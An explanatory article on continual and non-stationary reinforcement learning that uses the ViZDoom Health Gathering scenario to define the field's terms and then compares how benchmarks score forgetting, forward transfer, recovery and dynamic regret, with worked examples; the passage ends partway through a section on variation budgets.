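# Evaluating continual and non-stationary reinforcement learning: benchmarks, vision-only testbeds and how adaptation is measured

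## What continual and non-stationary reinforcement learning mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. Most research assumes that the environment's rules stay the same, so that the agent can find a good way of behaving and then stop learning. Continual and non-stationary reinforcement learning drop this assumption. The environment may change while the agent is learning or acting, and researchers want to know how quickly the agent adapts and which earlier abilities it loses.

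### A first-person game in the field's terms

Health Gathering is a scenario in ViZDoom, a research platform built on the engine of the 1993 shooter Doom. Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues (*ViZDoom*, 2016) designed the platform so that a program could play from what is on the screen. According to ViZDoom's *Default scenarios/environments*, the player stands in a rectangular room whose green, acidic floor causes damage at intervals. Medkits lie around the room, and new ones occasionally drop from above. The agent can turn left, turn right and move forward. It earns 1 point for every tic (one step of the game clock) that the player stays alive and loses 100 points when the player dies.

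The room, the acid, the medkits and the rules that connect them make up the environment. The points are the reward. One round, from the start until death or the time limit, is an episode, after which the game starts afresh. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing a button given what it receives from the game; in deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes the policy, and learning means changing the network's weights. The reward contains nothing about medkits, so the agent has to find out from experience that collecting them leads to a longer life and more points. It aims to maximise the return, the sum of future rewards

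$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones.

Researchers usually model a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. The state must contain everything that affects what happens next. A screen image leaves some of this out, such as the medkit behind the player and the time until the next one drops. Researchers call this partial observability and model it by adding an observation function, which turns the hidden state into the image the agent receives. An agent can make up for some of the missing information by remembering what it saw earlier.

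### What changes, and what drives the change

*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) gives the most general description of a changing environment, in which every part of the problem can depend on the time $t$: the reward, transition and observation functions, and even which states, actions and observations exist. Most experiments vary only a few of these.

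In Health Gathering, a change of reward might mean that the designer rewards the agent for reaching the far wall instead of for surviving. The room looks and works as before, but the old policy now pursues the wrong goal. A change of dynamics might mean that the acid burns twice as fast, or that medkits do harm. A change of observation might mean new wall textures or dimmer light. The best action in each position stays the same, but a network that learned to spot medkits against one background may miss them against another. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) points out that research has concentrated on changes of reward and dynamics, leaving changes of observation underexplored. Testbeds that give the agent only images are a natural place to study them.

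Khetarpal and colleagues also classify changes by their cause. A change is passive if it happens whatever the agent does, active if it depends on the agent's actions, and hybrid if both play a part. Rush hour arrives for a taxi-driving agent regardless of how it drives. By contrast, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe the system that matches riders with drivers at the ride-hailing company Lyft. Each match moves a driver across the city and so alters the matches available later. Whether this counts as a change in the environment depends on what the model tracks. In a model that tracks every driver's position, the same event is an ordinary move from one state to the next.

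A learning agent's data shifts even in a fixed environment. In Health Gathering, a beginner dies early and sees little beyond the opening seconds, while a better player reaches later situations. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* that the current policy determines which states and outcomes the agent encounters, so a failure to explore also limits the evidence from which it can later adapt. Non-stationary environments add another source of change.

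Khetarpal and colleagues observe that if everything could change arbitrarily at every moment, past experience would carry no information about the future. Researchers therefore assume that change has some structure. One common assumption is gradual drift, where a constant $C$ limits the speed of change: $|f(i,t) - f(i,t')| < C|t-t'|$ for any input $i$ and any two times $t$ and $t'$. Another is piecewise change, where the rules stay fixed for a while and then switch.

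### Why a fixed world can look as if it changes

Suppose the medkits in Health Gathering turn poisonous at some point and later become safe again. One can describe this either as a game whose rules change over time or as a game with fixed rules and a hidden clock. Khetarpal and colleagues prove that the two descriptions are equivalent. If the time $t$ is added to the state, so that the full state is $[s, t]$, and the agent observes only $s$, the transitions and rewards no longer vary. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) extends this point to any source of change, which can go into the unobserved part of the state.

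The equivalence also works in the other direction, which causes practical problems. An agent that receives too little information will see the same image lead to different results at different times, even though the rules have not changed. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that tries to get from an office to a printer and ends up in one of two places that both look like "hall" but call for different actions. If the agent always takes the same action in both, it needs an infinite number of steps on average to reach the printer. The big world hypothesis holds that the real world is far richer than any agent can represent, which implies that every agent has this problem to some degree.

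When performance falls after an unannounced change, the agent may have lost the ability to learn, or it may lack the memory to work out which situation it is in. *Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports both problems in a small grid world where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. Recent remedies for declining learning ability helped somewhat, but memory helped most. An experiment that tests only agents without memory cannot distinguish the two problems.

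### Two meanings of "continual"

Bowling and Elelimy (2025) write in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* that the field has no consensus definition of continual reinforcement learning. The loosest usage, which *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts, treats it as the same as reinforcement learning in non-stationary environments. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) distinguishes the two by emphasis, with work on non-stationary environments starting from assumptions about one environment and work on continual learning starting from what the algorithm must be able to do when entirely new tasks arrive.

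Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, offer a much stricter account. On their definition a problem is continual if "the best agents never stop learning". To make this exact, they start from a set of base agents, the agent basis $\Lambda_B$. For a neural network of a given size, the basis could contain every possible setting of the weights, each setting being one fixed way to behave. A learning rule such as gradient descent picks a member of the basis after each new experience, so learning amounts to a search through the basis. The search can end. An agent $\lambda$ reaches the basis if, after some history $h$ that can really occur, it acts like a single base agent $\lambda_B$ for ever:

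$$\exists h \; \exists \lambda_B \in \Lambda_B \; \forall h' : \; \lambda(hh') = \lambda_B(hh'),$$

where $h'$ is any possible continuation of $h$. A continual learning agent never reaches the basis, and a problem counts as continual reinforcement learning when every optimal agent is a continual learning agent.

Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world that contains ten MDPs, each with different walls and rewards. At every step there is a 0.001 chance that the environment switches to another MDP, and the agent's observations do not reveal which one is active. The researchers compared two versions of Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will bring. One kept a constant step size of 0.1, so it never stopped revising its estimates. The other reduced its step size to zero over time, as textbook convergence results require. Across 250 runs, the version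 that kept learning earned more reward, which the researchers call unsurprising.

Under this definition, whether a problem is continual depends on the choice of basis. A richer basis for the same grid world could include policies that remember recent events. One such policy would infer which of the ten MDPs is active and act accordingly. If that policy were optimal, an agent could settle on it, and the problem would no longer be continual. Abel and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, but argue that the basis is not arbitrary in practice because computing resources limit which networks anyone can build. That is a fair point, but it means the same game can be continual for a small network and not for a large one. The definition is also hard to apply as a test, since no finite run can show that an agent will never settle.

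Most experiments use "continual" in a weaker sense. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual benchmark as a sequence of tasks, each with fixed rules. The agent trains on the tasks one at a time and is expected to perform well on all of them. Nothing changes after the last task. If the screen shows which task is running, a large enough network could in principle hold one set of weights that plays every task, and under Abel and colleagues' definition an agent that found those weights could stop learning. The difficulty comes from the order in which experience arrives. A finite sequence can therefore measure how well an agent retains and reuses skills, but success on ten tasks does not show that the agent could keep learning indefinitely.

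### Stability and plasticity

An agent that learns tasks in order has to keep old skills (stability) and remain able to acquire new ones (plasticity). These goals conflict because both depend on the same weights. Zuffer, Burke and Harandi (2025), in *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, explain that training on a new task adjusts the weights that served earlier tasks. If the new task needs very different internal representations, the adjustment damages the old ones, causing catastrophic forgetting. The opposite failure is loss of plasticity, in which long training gradually leaves the network less able to learn anything new. Meinert and colleagues add a temporary failure, the stability gap, in which performance on old tasks drops sharply during a transition and later recovers, so tests run only at the end of each task would miss it.

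Khetarpal and colleagues trace forgetting to the objective that ordinary algorithms optimise. In their example, a taxi agent meets different traffic in the morning rush, at lunch and in the evening. If each update improves the policy only for the current traffic, a long morning of updates will degrade what the agent learned about evenings. An agent that weighted each period by its share of the expected future would make balanced updates. This also suggests that an agent ought to remember whatever is likely to matter again. They doubt that an agent must perform well on every past task, and compare it to a person who played tennis when young and has not practised since. Many benchmarks nevertheless give equal weight to all past tasks.

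Stability alone is easy to get, because an agent that stops updating forgets nothing. Storing a separate network for every task protects old skills and lets the agent learn new ones, but storage grows with the number of tasks. Pan and colleagues therefore treat scalability, the ability to learn many tasks with limited resources, as a third requirement.

### Algorithms and continual-learning methods

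Four general-purpose algorithms recur in the experiments. None was designed for changing environments.

- DQN (deep Q-network), from *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), trains a network to estimate the return of each action and learns from random samples of stored past experience.
- A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains a policy together with an estimate of how much reward each state promises, and it is the synchronous form of the parallel method A3C that Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*.
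- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) works on similar lines but limits how far each update can move the policy away from the one that gathered the data.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) learns from stored experience and rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its choices, which sustains exploration.

When the environment changes, old samples in the replay buffers of DQN and SAC help the network remember what it learned earlier, but they may also reflect rules that no longer hold.

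Continual-learning methods are added to such algorithms. Regularisation methods, of which elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is the standard example, penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Parameter isolation gives each task its own part of the network. PackNet, for example, prunes the network after a task, freezes the remaining weights and leaves the pruned ones free for later tasks. Rehearsal keeps some old experience and trains on it again. ClonEx-SAC, for instance, trains the policy to reproduce its earlier outputs on stored data. Pan and colleagues instead classify ClonEx-SAC as policy reuse, because it also explores each new task with whichever earlier policy earns the most reward there. Each family has different drawbacks. Penalties can make the network too rigid to learn, PackNet must be told which task it is on and eventually runs out of free weights, and rehearsal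 needs storage.

### The choices behind every evaluation

To test adaptation in Health Gathering, a researcher has to decide before training what will change. New wall textures test vision, while harmful medkits test whether the agent can abandon a habit. The researcher also needs a change schedule, which sets when, how often, how far and how abruptly the game changes. A switch after a million steps leaves the agent time to master each version of the game, while a switch every thousand steps may leave time only to track the changes.

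The researcher must also decide what to tell the agent. A task label identifies which version of the task is running, while an announced task boundary indicates only that a switch has happened. Either can make the problem easier, for example by indicating when to protect old weights. Meinert and colleagues list such signals among the conveniences of common experiments, along with finite task lists, resets and lifetime tuning. Lifetime tuning means choosing an algorithm's settings by running it over the whole period on which it will later be scored.

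The meaning of a result depends on the baselines used. Comparing a method with fine-tuning, in which the agent keeps training through every change, shows whether the method adds anything. Comparing it with retraining from scratch after each change shows whether earlier learning helped or hurt, and comparing it with a frozen policy, whose weights no longer change, shows whether the agent needed to keep learning. Joint training on all versions at once gives an upper reference for what one network can learn.

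Finally, the researcher has to choose what to score. In what Pan and colleagues call lifelong adaptation, only performance on new tasks counts, whereas most task-sequence benchmarks test the agent on every task it has met. Tang and colleagues average the reward over the agent's whole lifetime. An agent that forgets the old version of Health Gathering but relearns it within minutes would do well on the lifetime average and badly on a final test of all versions.

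## Scores for adaptation, forgetting and transfer

Most published scores are computed from a table of test results, which researchers average and compare in different ways. Others use only the reward the agent earns while it learns.

### The train-then-test matrix

Suppose an agent trains on three versions of Health Gathering in turn: the original, one with new wall textures, and one that pays the agent for reaching the far wall. After each stage the researcher stops training and tests the agent on all three. On a normalised scale, where a random agent gets 0 and a strong reference gets 1, some invented results are:

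| | Test on task 1 | Test on task 2 | Test on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| After training on task 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| After training on task 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) proposed scores for image classifiers based on a matrix $R$, where $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training on tasks 1 to $i$. Reinforcement learning researchers use the same matrix with success rates or normalised returns instead of accuracy. The diagonal shows how well the agent learned each task, the entries below it show what the agent kept, and the entries above it show how well the agent did on tasks it had not yet trained on. Some papers put the tested task first, including *CORA* (Powers, Xing and colleagues, 2021), a suite of benchmarks for continual reinforcement learning. Copying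 a formula from one convention to the other without swapping the indices confuses forgetting with forward transfer.

Final average performance is the mean of the last row:

$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_{N,j}$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks. Here it is (0.3 + 0.6 + 0.7)/3 = 0.53. This score ignores everything that happened earlier. Díaz-Rodríguez, Filliat and colleagues (2018), in *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting*, wanted a score that reflects performance at every stage, so they average the diagonal and everything below it:

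$$A = \frac{2}{N(N+1)}\sum_{i \ge j} R_{i,j}$$

The six entries add up to 3.8, which gives $A$ = 0.63. Task 1 enters this average three times and task 3 only once, so $A$ depends more on the early tasks than $P$ does.

Many papers also plot average performance during training, and the choice of denominator can reverse the direction of the curve. *Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, divides by all $N$ tasks, including those the agent hasn't seen yet. Pan and colleagues divide by the number of tasks seen so far. On the matrix above, the first method gives a rising curve (0.30, 0.50, 0.53) and the second gives a falling one (0.80, 0.70, 0.53).

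### Forgetting and backward transfer

Forgetting compares the score at the end of training on a task with the score on the same task at the end of the whole sequence:

$$F = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N-1} \left(R_{j,j} - R_{N,j}\right)$$

The agent lost 0.5 on task 1 and 0.3 on task 2, so its average forgetting is 0.40. Backward transfer, as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define it, is the same quantity with the opposite sign, −0.40. Positive backward transfer means that later training improved earlier skills.

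Several variants share these names:

- Wołczyk and colleagues divide by $N$, although the last task has had no time to fade and always contributes zero. The same agent then scores 0.27. The difference shrinks as sequences grow, to 5% with twenty tasks.
- Pan and colleagues set negative values to zero for each task. An agent that loses 0.2 on one task and gains 0.2 on another then has forgetting of 0.1 where the signed version gives 0.
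- Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues average backward transfer after every task and get −0.37 here, because they also count the loss on task 1 midway through the sequence.
- Powers and colleagues measure the fall from the best earlier end-of-task score, divide by the highest return the agent reached on that task during the run, and multiply by 10. An agent that falls from 100 points to 50 gets the same result as one that falls from 10 to 5.

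If forgetting is divided by $N$, a simple identity connects it with final average performance:

$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_{j,j} - F_N$$

In the example, 0.80 − 0.27 = 0.53. Kessler, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2022), in *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly expect final performance and forgetting to be anti-correlated, since both depend on the last row. Good results on both are therefore weaker evidence than two independent results would be. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato recommend choosing the model with higher backward transfer when two models have similar final averages. The identity casts doubt on this, because if the final averages are equal, the model with higher backward transfer must have performed worse on the tasks when it first learned them.

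A forgetting score is informative only alongside a score for how much the agent learned, because an agent that learns nothing has nothing to forget. Kessler and colleagues trained IMPALA, a general-purpose algorithm, for 750,000 steps on each of three small grid-world tasks, and it scored 0.00 for both performance and forgetting. *ARROW* (2026), which proposes a replay method for agents that learn a model of their environment, similarly reports that a variant of SAC had low forgetting on six Atari games because its returns were close to those of a random policy.

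### Two agents that swap places

We call the agent in the matrix the quick agent. A steady agent, trained on the same three tasks, has the rows (0.6, 0.1, 0.0), (0.6, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.5). It learns less from each task than the quick agent does, but forgets none of it.

| Score | Quick agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final average | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Forgetting | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Lower-triangle average $A$ | 0.63 | 0.58 |
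| Average at the end of each task's training | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Average while learning | 0.43 | 0.32 |

The last row assumes that the score on each task rises linearly during training. The steady agent wins on the first two scores and the quick agent on the other three. The first two matter most if old tasks will return and the agent will have no chance to retrain. If the agent only ever faces the current task, the last row is closer to what its owner cares about.

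Combining several scores into one number still requires choosing how much each one counts. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues built a weighted total from accuracy, transfer, memory use and computation, and applied it to five ways of training an image classifier. With equal weights, plain fine-tuning came second, just ahead of retraining on all the data so far, because it used less memory and computation. Its accuracy $A$ was only 0.38, against 0.72 for retraining. When accuracy carried 40% of the weight, fine-tuning came last and EWC rose from fourth place to second.

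### What forward transfer can mean

Training on earlier tasks can improve an agent's initial performance on a new task, speed up its learning, or raise its final performance. Researchers call all of these forward transfer.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measure the head start. They take the score on each task just before training on it and subtract $b_i$, the score of an untrained network:

$$\mathrm{FWT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N}\left(R_{i-1,i} - b_i\right)$$

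This is zero-shot transfer, since the agent has no experience of the task. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues drop the subtraction and average everything above the diagonal. Powers and colleagues compare the agent's score on each untrained task with its score at the very start of the run, then normalise as they do for forgetting. Their zero-shot forward transfer is

$$Z_{i,j} = \frac{10}{|r_{i,\max}|}\left(r_{i,j} - r_{i,0}\right)$$

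where $r_{i,j}$ is the return on task $i$ after training on task $j$, $r_{i,0}$ is the return before any training and $r_{i,\max}$ is the highest return on task $i$ during the run. If the untrained agent scores 0, the quick agent's value for task 2 after training on task 1 is 10 × 0.1/0.9 = 1.1.

Continual World's version measures learning speed instead. Let $p_i(t)$ be the score on task $i$ after $t$ steps of training on it, and let $\Delta$ be the number of training steps per task. The area under the learning curve (AUC) is

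$$\mathrm{AUC}_i = \frac{p_i(1) + p_i(2) + \dots + p_i(\Delta)}{\Delta}$$

which is the curve's average height while the agent trains on the task. A fresh agent trained on that task alone provides a reference, $\mathrm{AUC}^{b}_i$, and forward transfer is

$$\mathrm{FT}_i = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_i - \mathrm{AUC}^{b}_i}{1 - \mathrm{AUC}^{b}_i}$$

*Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026), a study of robots that follow spoken or written instructions, takes the score a continually trained model reaches at the end of a task and subtracts the final score of a model trained only on that task. This difference does not measure learning speed.

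To compare these definitions on the quick agent, suppose a fresh agent's score climbs in a straight line from 0 to 0.9 on task 2 and from 0 to 1.0 on task 3. The fresh agent's AUCs are 0.45 and 0.50, and the quick agent's are 0.50 and 0.40.

| What the researcher compares | Forward transfer of the quick agent |
|---|---|
| Score just before training, against an untrained agent | 0.10 |
| Average above the diagonal | 0.07 |
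| Learning curves, averaged over tasks 2 and 3 | −0.05 |
| Score at the end of training, against single-task training | −0.15 |

The same run therefore shows positive or negative transfer depending on the definition. The agent had a small head start on both tasks, but it learned task 3 more slowly than a fresh agent and reached a lower level of performance. Pan and colleagues warn against confusing zero-shot transfer with the AUC version, which they treat as the standard.

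Measuring an agent's head start on a new task takes little compute. Powers and colleagues concede that comparing with independently trained agents might be more accurate, but it roughly doubles the compute, and they wanted a benchmark that needs less. Their score misses any benefit that appears only once training begins, so an agent that scores 0 on a new task and then masters it in half the usual time gets no credit. Zero-shot success also requires the agent to work out what a new task demands, and Lopez-Paz and Ranzato note that a bare task number doesn't give a model enough information.

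Agents that start from a large pretrained model pose a different problem, because they may do well on a new task before the training under study. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) therefore adds a test on tasks held out of the training sequence, to check whether continual training preserves or improves the model's initial general ability.

### The denominator in forward transfer

Continual World's formula divides by $1 - \mathrm{AUC}^b$, the room for improvement above the fresh agent. This makes sense for gains, where a value of 0.5 means that earlier learning closed half of the remaining gap. It makes less sense for losses, which are not a share of that room. Suppose a continual agent has an AUC of 0.85 on an easy task where a fresh agent has 0.90. Its forward transfer is −0.05/0.10 = −0.5. If it has 0.15 on a hard task where a fresh agent has 0.20, its forward transfer is −0.05/0.80, or about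 −0.06. The same absolute loss counts eight times as much on the easy task.

The range of forward transfer also depends on the task. If the reference AUC is $r$, it can range from $-r/(1-r)$ to 1, so the minimum is −0.25 when $r$ is 0.20 and −9 when $r$ is 0.90. One easy task that the agent fails to learn can therefore outweigh gains on all the others. If $r$ is 1, the formula divides by zero. Wołczyk and colleagues point this out and chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard within a million steps.

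Other works use the same name with a different denominator. Kessler and colleagues print a formula that divides by the continual agent's own AUC, while *ARROW* divides by the reference itself.

| Reference AUC → agent's AUC | Divide by 1 − reference | Divide by 1 − agent's AUC | Divide by reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 → 0.85 | −0.50 | −0.33 | −0.06 |
| 0.20 → 0.15 | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.25 |
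| 0.90 → 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 0.20 → 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

Dividing by the reference magnifies scores on hard tasks instead of easy ones. Dividing by one minus the agent's own AUC lets the score grow without bound as the agent approaches a perfect AUC. Kessler and colleagues report a forward transfer of 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.83 across 20 runs for one agent. Unstable training alone could produce such a spread, but a denominator that varies from run to run can widen it. The transfer scores from these works cannot be compared directly, but the AUCs for each task could be, because the plain difference in AUC is 0.05 in every row above.

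A forward transfer of 0.2 is hard to judge without knowing how much transfer the tasks allow. Wołczyk and colleagues estimated this by training an agent on one task, fine-tuning it on another, and repeating the procedure for every pair. For each task after the first, they took the best transfer from any single earlier task. They then added up these values and divided by the total number of tasks, so the first task counts as zero. The estimate is 0.46 for the sequence of twenty tasks. An agent could exceed it by combining skills from several tasks. The estimate has the same denominator as forward transfer, so easy tasks influence it more than hard ones.

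### Reward, adaptation speed and recovery

The simplest score that a researcher can take during learning is the reward per step over the agent's whole lifetime of $T$ steps:

$$\bar{r} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t$$

Average return over the whole run reflects the reward lost to exploration, to drops after each change and to slow recoveries. *Demonstration-Guided Continual Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2025) keeps the three Continual World scores but adds a curve of average return, because the final average doesn't show how the agent performed during training.

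*Tracking Drift*, a study of exploration in changing environments, derives two further scores from the same curve. *Tracking Drift* (2026) first divides the area under an agent's reward curve by the area that SAC achieves when nothing changes. The second score, the drop-area ratio, compares each agent with itself:

$$\mathrm{DropRatio} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{AUC}^{\text{changing}}}{\mathrm{AUC}^{\text{steady}}}$$

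Normalised area and drop-area ratio can disagree. On a small navigation task with abrupt changes, plain PPO had a normalised area of 0.75, while a version of SAC that explores more when its predictions begin to fail had 0.88. But PPO had the better (lower) drop-area ratio, 0.16 against 0.22, because it had performed worse in the steady environment and so had less performance to lose. A low ratio shows that change reduced performance only slightly relative to the agent's own normal level, which may be poor.

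Adaptation speed is usually the number of steps an agent needs to reach a set performance level, and that level is hard to choose. *ARROW* uses 85% of the best median performance that any method in the comparison achieves, so adding one strong competitor raises the threshold for every method. Agents that never reach the threshold have no speed to report. In one ordering of *ARROW*'s Atari games, only a competing agent, DreamerV3, reached it, while in the reverse ordering only the paper's own agent did.

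Recovery time starts the clock at a change. For a run with $K$ abrupt changes, *Tracking Drift* defines it as

$$\mathrm{Rec} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(t^{(k)}_{\text{recover}} - t^{(k)}_{\text{change}}\right)$$

where $t_{\text{recover}}$ is the first step at which performance returns to its level before the change. Suppose training lasts a million steps and one agent falls from 0.8 to 0.2, then needs 50,000 steps to get back to 0.8. Its recovery time is 5%. A weaker agent that falls from 0.3 to 0.2 and is back at 0.3 after 10,000 steps gets 1%, the better result, although it never plays well. The old level may also be the wrong target. If poisonous medkits make long survival impossible, no agent can return to its earlier score. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of agents that adapt through memory instead of weight updates, recommends counting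 the steps to a near-optimal return in the new conditions. That solves both problems, provided the researcher knows what a near-optimal return would be.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds rules for edge cases in measuring recovery time. Recovery time is 0 if the agent has nothing to recover from. If the agent recovers, the time runs from the change until it reaches the target after its lowest point, so a brief rebound before then does not count. If it fails to recover, its recovery time is the length of the observation window. This last rule gives every run a number, but it does not distinguish an agent that would have recovered one step later from one that never would. Averages therefore depend on the window, and readers need to know how many runs failed to recover. The framework also separates performance immediately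 after the change, before the agent has learned from the new conditions, from performance as learning continues. An agent whose vision copes with new wall textures may do well on the first measure without adapting.

### Dynamic regret

Regret is the reward an agent misses compared with some better policy. The older notion, static regret, uses the single fixed policy that would have done best over the whole period. *Dynamic Regret of Policy Optimization in Non-stationary Environments* (2020) argues that comparing with the best policy for each episode is more natural when the environment changes:

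$$\text{D-Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V_k^{\pi^{*}_k} - V_k^{\pi_k}\right)$$

Here $V_k^{\pi}$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in episode $k$, $\pi^{*}_k$ is the best policy for that episode, and $\pi_k$ is the policy the agent used.

Suppose medkits heal for ten episodes of Health Gathering and poison for the next ten. Collecting them earns 100 points per episode at first and 20 later, while avoiding them earns 40 at first and 60 later. An agent that always collects earns 1,200 points and one that always avoids earns 1,000, so collecting is the best fixed policy. The collecting agent's static regret is therefore 0, even though it never adapts. Using the best policy for each episode would earn 1,600, so the collecting agent's dynamic regret is 400. An agent that switches to avoiding after two poisonous episodes earns 1,520 and has a dynamic regret of 80.

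*Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that minimising dynamic regret amounts to maximising total reward. If two agents face the same changes, the best achievable total reward is the same for both, so regret and total reward rank them identically. Regret also shows how much more reward an agent could have gained. The two rankings can differ when the agents' own actions drive the changes, because the agents then no longer face the same environment.

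The survey *Reinforcement Learning* gives a step-by-step version, which sums the difference in immediate reward between the best action and the agent's action in each state the agent reaches. Taken literally, this fits Health Gathering badly. The agent earns one point on nearly every tic whatever it does, so walking away from a medkit doesn't lower its reward at that step, but it shortens the agent's life and so lowers its total reward. The episode version includes that loss.

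Either version of regret requires knowing the best policy at every moment. Researchers can compute that policy for small problems and derive theoretical bounds that depend on how much the environment changes. For a game played from pixels, they have to substitute a strong agent trained separately in each condition, so the accuracy of the regret depends on how close that agent is to optimal.

### Testing during learning and pausing to test

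Reward during learning comes from the agent's current task, so it doesn't measure performance on old tasks until they return. To fill in the matrix, researchers pause training and run the agent on every task without letting it learn from the test. Powers and colleagues acknowledge that a continual agent in the real world would not stop for this, but defend the pauses as a benefit of simulation because they let researchers measure what the agent remembers, what its experience contributes to new tasks and how it copes with environments it has not seen. They pause training at regular intervals, run the agent for ten episodes of every task and smooth the results with a moving average.

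The smoothing can hide the changes that the test is supposed to find. For Procgen, a set of procedurally generated video games, each smoothed score is the average of 20 tests run 250,000 steps apart, so it covers 5 million steps, as long as one whole visit to a game.

Poole, Quinn and colleagues (2026) report two numbers in *Don't Forget the Critic* to catch temporary drops such as the stability gap. Final transfer is the change in an agent's return on task $i$ from just before to just after training on task $j$, divided by the highest return on task $i$. Worst transfer replaces the return after training with the lowest return on task $i$ during that training. In the example, training on task 2 takes the quick agent from 0.8 to 0.5 on task 1, a final transfer of −0.38. If its return had dipped to 0.2 during training, its worst transfer would be −0.75.

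*ARROW* uses a worst-case accuracy that can be updated at any step. At step $n$, while the agent trains on task $k$, it is

$$\mathrm{WC}_n = \frac{1}{k}\,q_k(n) + \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right) m_k$$

where $q_k(n)$ is the current score on task $k$ and $m_k$ is the average of the lowest scores on the earlier tasks since the agent finished training on each. With the end-of-task tests alone, the quick agent's worst-case accuracy after task 3 is 0.53, the same as its final average. If it had dipped to 0.1 on task 1 at some point, the figure would be 0.47. A minimum is sensitive to noise, however. With only a few test episodes each time, more frequent testing produces lower minima by chance, so agents need the same testing schedule for a fair comparison.

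Learning stops during a paused test, so the test cannot distinguish an agent that has lost a skill for good from one that could regain it quickly. Repeating the task sequence can reveal the difference. ARROW's maximum forgetting is the drop in a task's score from the end of its first visit to just before its second. By then, each task has faced interference from all the others, whereas in a single pass the first task faces far more than the last. A recovery ratio divides the score at the end of the second visit by the score at the end of the first. It favours agents with a poor first visit, because going from 0.1 to 0.2 gives 2.0, while holding steady at 0.8 gives 1.0. It also ignores speed, which the in-context survey covers by measuring the time an agent needs to recover when an old condition returns.

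Forward and backward transfer are hard to tell apart when tasks repeat. If task 1 returns after task 3, training on task 3 affects a task that is both past and future. Poole and colleagues therefore drop the distinction and report how each task affects every other task.

### Scores that need task boundaries

An evaluator can know the task boundaries without revealing them to the agent. Gradual drift has no such boundaries, so several scores cannot be used.

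| Score | What the evaluator needs | Usable under gradual drift? |
|---|---|---|
| Final average | A fixed list of conditions to test | Yes, if the researcher picks the conditions |
| $A$, forgetting, backward transfer | The end of training on each task | No |
| Zero-shot and AUC forward transfer | The start of each task; for AUC also its end and a reference run | No |
| Recovery time | The moment of each change | No |
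| Lifetime reward | Only the rewards | Yes |
| Drop-area ratio | The same agent's run in a steady environment | Yes |
| Dynamic regret | The best policy at each moment | Yes, where anyone can compute it |

*Tracking Drift* reports normalised area and drop-area ratio for steady, abrupt, linear, periodic and mixed schedules, but recovery time only for abrupt changes.

To measure forgetting under drift, a researcher has to create artificial boundaries, for example by saving copies of the environment at chosen moments and testing the agent on them later. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato point out that the matrix can have more rows than tasks, up to one for every training example. More rows give a finer learning curve, but the columns still depend on which moments the researcher saved. An agent will seem to forget little between two copies taken close together, because they are nearly the same task, but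 the same agent can look forgetful if the copies are taken far apart.

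## What theory proves about learning in a changing environment

For small problems, theorists can prove bounds on dynamic regret. A regret bound is a formula that an algorithm's regret stays below, usually with high probability, in every environment that meets certain assumptions. These must include a limit on how much the environment changes.

### The variation budget

The usual limit is a variation budget $B$, a cap on the total change over $T$ steps. *Non-Stationarity in RL*, an overview of algorithms with proven guarantees, defines one budget for rewards and one for transitions:

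$$B_r = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_{s,a} |r_{t+1}(s,a) - r_t(s,a)|, \qquad B_p = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_{s,a} \lVert P_{t+1}(\cdot|s,a) - P_t(\cdot|s,a)\rVert_1$$

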